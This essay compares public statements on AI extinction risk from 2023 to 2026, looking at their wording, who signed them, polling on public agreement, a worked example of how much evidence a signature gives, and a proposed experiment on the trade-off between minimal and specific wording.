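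*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of the Superintelligence Statement, which the same institute released in October 2025. In 30 words, its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gave their reasons in about 130 words and then made a single request.

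| Text | Words | Request | Signers at or near release | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 | Stop training the largest models for at least six months | More than 1,100 | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, few people from the leading labs |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | 22 | Make extinction risk a global priority | More than 350 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Hinton and Bengio |
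| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | 30 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | More than 700 | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | About 160 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | More than 1,100 | Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |

The totals are a poor measure of how many experts each text attracted. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on the pause letter at its launch, and the institute's page now shows 31,810. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported 700 signers for the Superintelligence Statement, and the institute's website now shows 134,015. Most of those people joined after the launch, and few of them can be AI researchers. The one-sentence statement had just over 500 prominent signers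 when Time published *Dan Hendrycks*, but its list consists of AI experts and public figures. Some early names on the pause letter were also false. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had maliciously added others to the list before it was ready to publish.

Many prominent people who had not signed the pause letter signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The statement has no technical detail at all, so he more likely signed it because it was mild than because it was precise. Eliezer Yudkowsky also declined to sign the letter and then signed the statement. He had argued in *Time* for shutting down AI development, so he almost certainly did not decline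 because he doubted the danger.

Length does not seem to have kept company leaders from signing the Superintelligence Statement. It is only eight words longer than the 2023 sentence, but the institute's announcement lists no head of a leading AI company among its signers. *Pacing the Frontier* is seven times as long as the 2023 sentence and makes a specific request, and Amodei signed it. The request is for tools that could slow AI development later, so it places little burden on the signers' employers now.

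Four cases can't isolate the effect of wording, because the circumstances also changed. Meta's leaders did not sign in 2023, and Meta AI's chief scientist may have signed in 2026 because AI had advanced so much since then. The pause letter may have made the one-sentence statement easier to sign by getting people to discuss the subject ten weeks earlier. The organisers also approached different people.

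A statement that makes an accusation has even fewer possible signers. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a November statement whose signers want to "curb Anthropic's political influence". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, signed both that statement and the 2023 sentence. Amodei could hardly have signed both, since he runs Anthropic.

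### Signing without agreeing

People who sign a long, detailed text do not necessarily agree with it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an AI researcher, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one signer had not read the whole letter.

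The signers mainly wanted to draw attention to the issue. Some wanted regulators to act, and others wanted the public to understand AI better. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Everyone who replied agreed that AI companies were moving too fast, a view that a one-sentence statement could have expressed.

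Struckman and Kupiec's interviews show that the 600-word letter was not a reliable guide to what an individual signer believed. We can't tell from them what share of all signers disagreed with the letter, because about three-quarters of the people emailed did not contribute, and the students made a special effort to reach signers at their own university.

The 22-word sentence had the same problem. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed it, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison, and agreed that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear weapons among the dangers that deserve serious effort. He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction".

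*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) suggested that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. This was a guess about the signers' views, but the statement they signed gives no date, so it doesn't contradict the guess.

Even an explicit demand can be interpreted in different ways. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the Superintelligence Statement as a call for a ban. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement also doesn't define how broad the scientific consensus must be, or who would judge whether the public had agreed.

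*Pacing the Frontier* partly deals with this problem by publishing about 100 personal comments from signers, which let readers see how their views differ without anyone having to negotiate a longer text. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate, and wanted them to start designing these voluntarily. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented effort could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted the race itself to slow down, which goes further than the statement's request for tools.

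### How much a signature should tell a reader

A list of signers for a strong text can be better evidence than a longer list for a mild one, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an expert signs the mild text with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.4 if it is not, and signs the strong text with probability 0.3 if the risk is serious and 0.1 if it is not.

A reader's odds are the probability that the risk is serious divided by the probability that it is not. Each expert's decision should multiply those odds by the following amounts:

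| Decision | Mild text | Strong text |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 |
| Refuses | 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 | 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78 |

A refusal of the mild text is slightly more informative than a refusal of the strong one, because the strong text is one that most experts would refuse anyway. But a signature on the strong text is worth much more. To see the combined effect, suppose the organisers ask ten experts, who decide independently, and the reader starts with a 50% belief that the risk is serious. If the risk is in fact serious, about three of the ten will sign the strong text and seven will refuse. The reader's odds are then multiplied by

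3³ × (7/9)⁷ ≈ 4.6,

which raises the reader's belief to 82%. Here are the results for both texts, assuming that exactly the expected number sign:

| The truth | Mild text: signers | Reader's belief afterwards | Strong text: signers | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is serious | 6 of 10 | 69% | 3 of 10 | 82% |
| The risk is not serious | 4 of 10 | 31% | 1 of 10 | 24% |

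In both cases, an ideal reader, who knows how many experts the organisers asked and how likely each was to sign, ends up closer to the truth with the strong text.

A reader who sees only the number of signers may reach the wrong conclusion. If the organisers ask 1,000 experts, the mild text will get about 600 signatures if the risk is serious and 400 if it is not. The strong text will get about 300 if the risk is serious and 100 if it is not. A reader impressed by long lists will find 400 names on the mild text more convincing than 300 on the strong one, even though 400 is the number to expect if the risk is not serious and 300 is the number to expect if it is. None of the four AI texts comes with the number of people who saw it and declined to sign.

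Both texts become weaker evidence if signers copy one another. Six independent signatures would multiply the odds by 1.5⁶ ≈ 11 for the mild text and by 3⁶ = 729 for the strong one, before counting any refusals. If the other five experts signed only because the first one had, all six signatures together multiply the odds by only 1.5 or 3, the same as a single signature.

Some signers probably copied others. Roose named Hinton among the first experts to receive the one-sentence 2023 statement, and some lab staff may have signed because he had. Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that the pause letter could have a public impact "given the main signatories". That is a sensible reason to sign, but a signature given for that reason adds no evidence about the danger.

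The strong text is better evidence only if experts' decisions whether to sign it depend on how serious they think the risk is. Suppose many people sign it for publicity, so that the probability of signing is 0.3 if the risk is serious and 0.25 if it is not. A signature then multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by only 1.2, less than a signature on the mild text does. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest the pause letter had this weakness. Refusals can mislead too, since an expert may fear extinction but dislike the proposed policy, or think, as Yudkowsky evidently did, that it doesn't go far enough.

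### Agreeing with a sentence and being persuaded by it

Most Americans agreed with the 2023 sentence in a poll taken a few days after its release. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 adults online on 2–3 June 2023 and adjusted the results to match the US population. An estimated 59% agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. When asked about support instead, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

These figures measure how acceptable the sentence was, not how many minds it changed. Rethink Priorities had no control group and did not ask respondents for their views before they read the sentence. A sentence that everyone already believed would get 100% agreement without persuading anyone. Minimal wording attracts signers because it contains less to reject, and it probably increases public agreement for the same reason.

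Other answers in the poll suggest that many people agreed without being very alarmed. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all about AI's negative effects on their daily lives. Worry had hardly changed since Rethink Priorities' mid-April poll. A randomly chosen adult in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April, where 50% would mean no difference. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the sentence might not support specific policies.

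Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents to give reasons for their view of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the 342 answers from people who disagreed. The most common reasons were that other problems mattered more (36%), that AI would not cause extinction (23%) and that AI was not a threat yet (22%). Among younger people who disagreed, 43% said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older people. Many mentioned climate change, which is not in the CAIS statement.

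Many respondents objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which takes up ten of the sentence's 22 words. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. The word "alongside" is part of the difficulty. Some readers may take it to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, and others that AI is only one of several large risks that governments should work on. Yet the comparison persuaded Schneier to sign.

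Their answers don't prove that more people would have agreed with the sentence without the comparison. People often explain an opinion only after forming it, and these respondents might have found another reason to disagree. Some who thought AI less dangerous than nuclear war may still have wanted governments to reduce the risk. Rethink Priorities suggested an experiment to compare messages with and without references to extinction and to other threats.

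### The case for minimal wording

The best argument for a minimal statement is that people who disagree about almost everything else can sign it. Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. The Columbia Journalism Review explained that the signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Some of them would not have signed a statement that addressed either question.

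Having a broad range of signers matters most if the aim is to create common knowledge, which doesn't require them to agree on licences or a treaty. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who says he initiated the 2023 statement, told Canadian members of parliament that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers had feared for their careers if they raised it. A long list of little-known signers from many universities and companies might help such researchers more than a detailed proposal from a dozen famous ones.

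A short text also gives opponents less to attack. Within weeks of the pause letter, people were arguing over whether a pause was possible, whether it was a good idea and whether the letter addressed the right risks. The one-sentence statement did not ask for a pause, so it did not raise the question of whether one was possible. It was also short enough for Ursula von der Leyen to read out in full, whereas a politician quoting a 600-word letter has to choose which parts to use.

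### The case against it

Critics soon objected to what the one-sentence statement left out. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collected comments from British academics. Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at the University of Bath, complained that the sentence did not indicate how AI could kill eight billion people, and thought its writers should explain. This is a fair demand, because the statement gives readers who don't already trust the signers no reason to believe them.

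Respect for the signers may not be enough to persuade readers either. In *Existential Risk?*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that the signers included scientists he really respected, but he still did not see how AI could cause extinction and asked for a conversation about realistic risks. Ng was unusually well informed and so more likely than most people to want reasons, but the regulators, company engineers and others who would have to act on a warning are often well informed too.

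When a statement doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, readers may supply their own explanation. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a robotics lecturer at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the statement was mainly about people misusing AI, for example to develop chemical weapons. The statement doesn't mention misuse, or any weapons except nuclear ones. He may have been thinking of other material from the Center for AI Safety. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute thought that talk of superintelligence distracted attention from the companies developing AI. That charge would have been harder to make if the executives who signed the statement had signed one that asked for legal limits on their own companies.

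The lack of a request also makes the statement easy to endorse without doing anything new. It is harder to tell whether a government has made extinction risk "a global priority" than whether a company has stopped training a model. Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement, called it "a watershed moment", but he also told the Canadian members of parliament that the world was still not taking the steps it needed to. He asked them for immediate action to slow or pause AI development internationally, which the statement does not call for.

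Minimal wording therefore suits organisers who want to make a subject respectable much better than it suits those who want a particular law. Organisers who want both can first use a short statement to show how many people share a concern, then ask its signers to sign a specific request. The second list would probably be shorter, but the organisers would know how many people they had asked, so readers could also learn something from the refusals.

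### An experiment that would test the trade-off

It is unclear whether anyone has run an experiment that varies both the wording of an AI statement and the number of its signers. Hoes and Gilardi, AI Impacts and the Existential Risk Observatory did not vary both in their tests of AI messages. Such an experiment would need two stages, because wording can affect both who signs a text and how readers respond to it.

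In the first stage, researchers would write three versions of a statement:

- the 2023 sentence alone
- the same sentence with about 100 words on how AI could cause extinction
- the same sentence with a request that governments license the largest models

They would send each version to 2,000 randomly chosen AI researchers, without showing them who else had signed, and record signatures, refusals and unanswered invitations separately. The results would show how much the explanation and the request each reduce the number of signers, without any effect from researchers copying one another.

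In the second stage, the researchers would show some members of the public one randomly chosen version with the names of either 20 or 100 of its real signers. This would be honest as long as at least 100 people had signed each version. Other participants would read a version with no names, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the signers. A control group would read about something else. Everyone would then estimate how many AI researchers share the concern, and report their own belief, worry, and support for licences and for a measure that none of the versions mentions.

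Another group of participants would see each version with its actual number of signers and the number of researchers invited. This comparison matters most to organisers. If 600 researchers signed the sentence alone and 150 signed the version with the request, it would show whether the stronger wording made up for having 450 fewer signers.

The second stage would need about 1,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions. Testing whether extra names help one version more than another by that amount would take about 3,100 people for each combination of wording and number of names, or nearly 19,000 for all six. The true differences could easily be smaller, since a whole consensus message changes belief by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take four times as many people.
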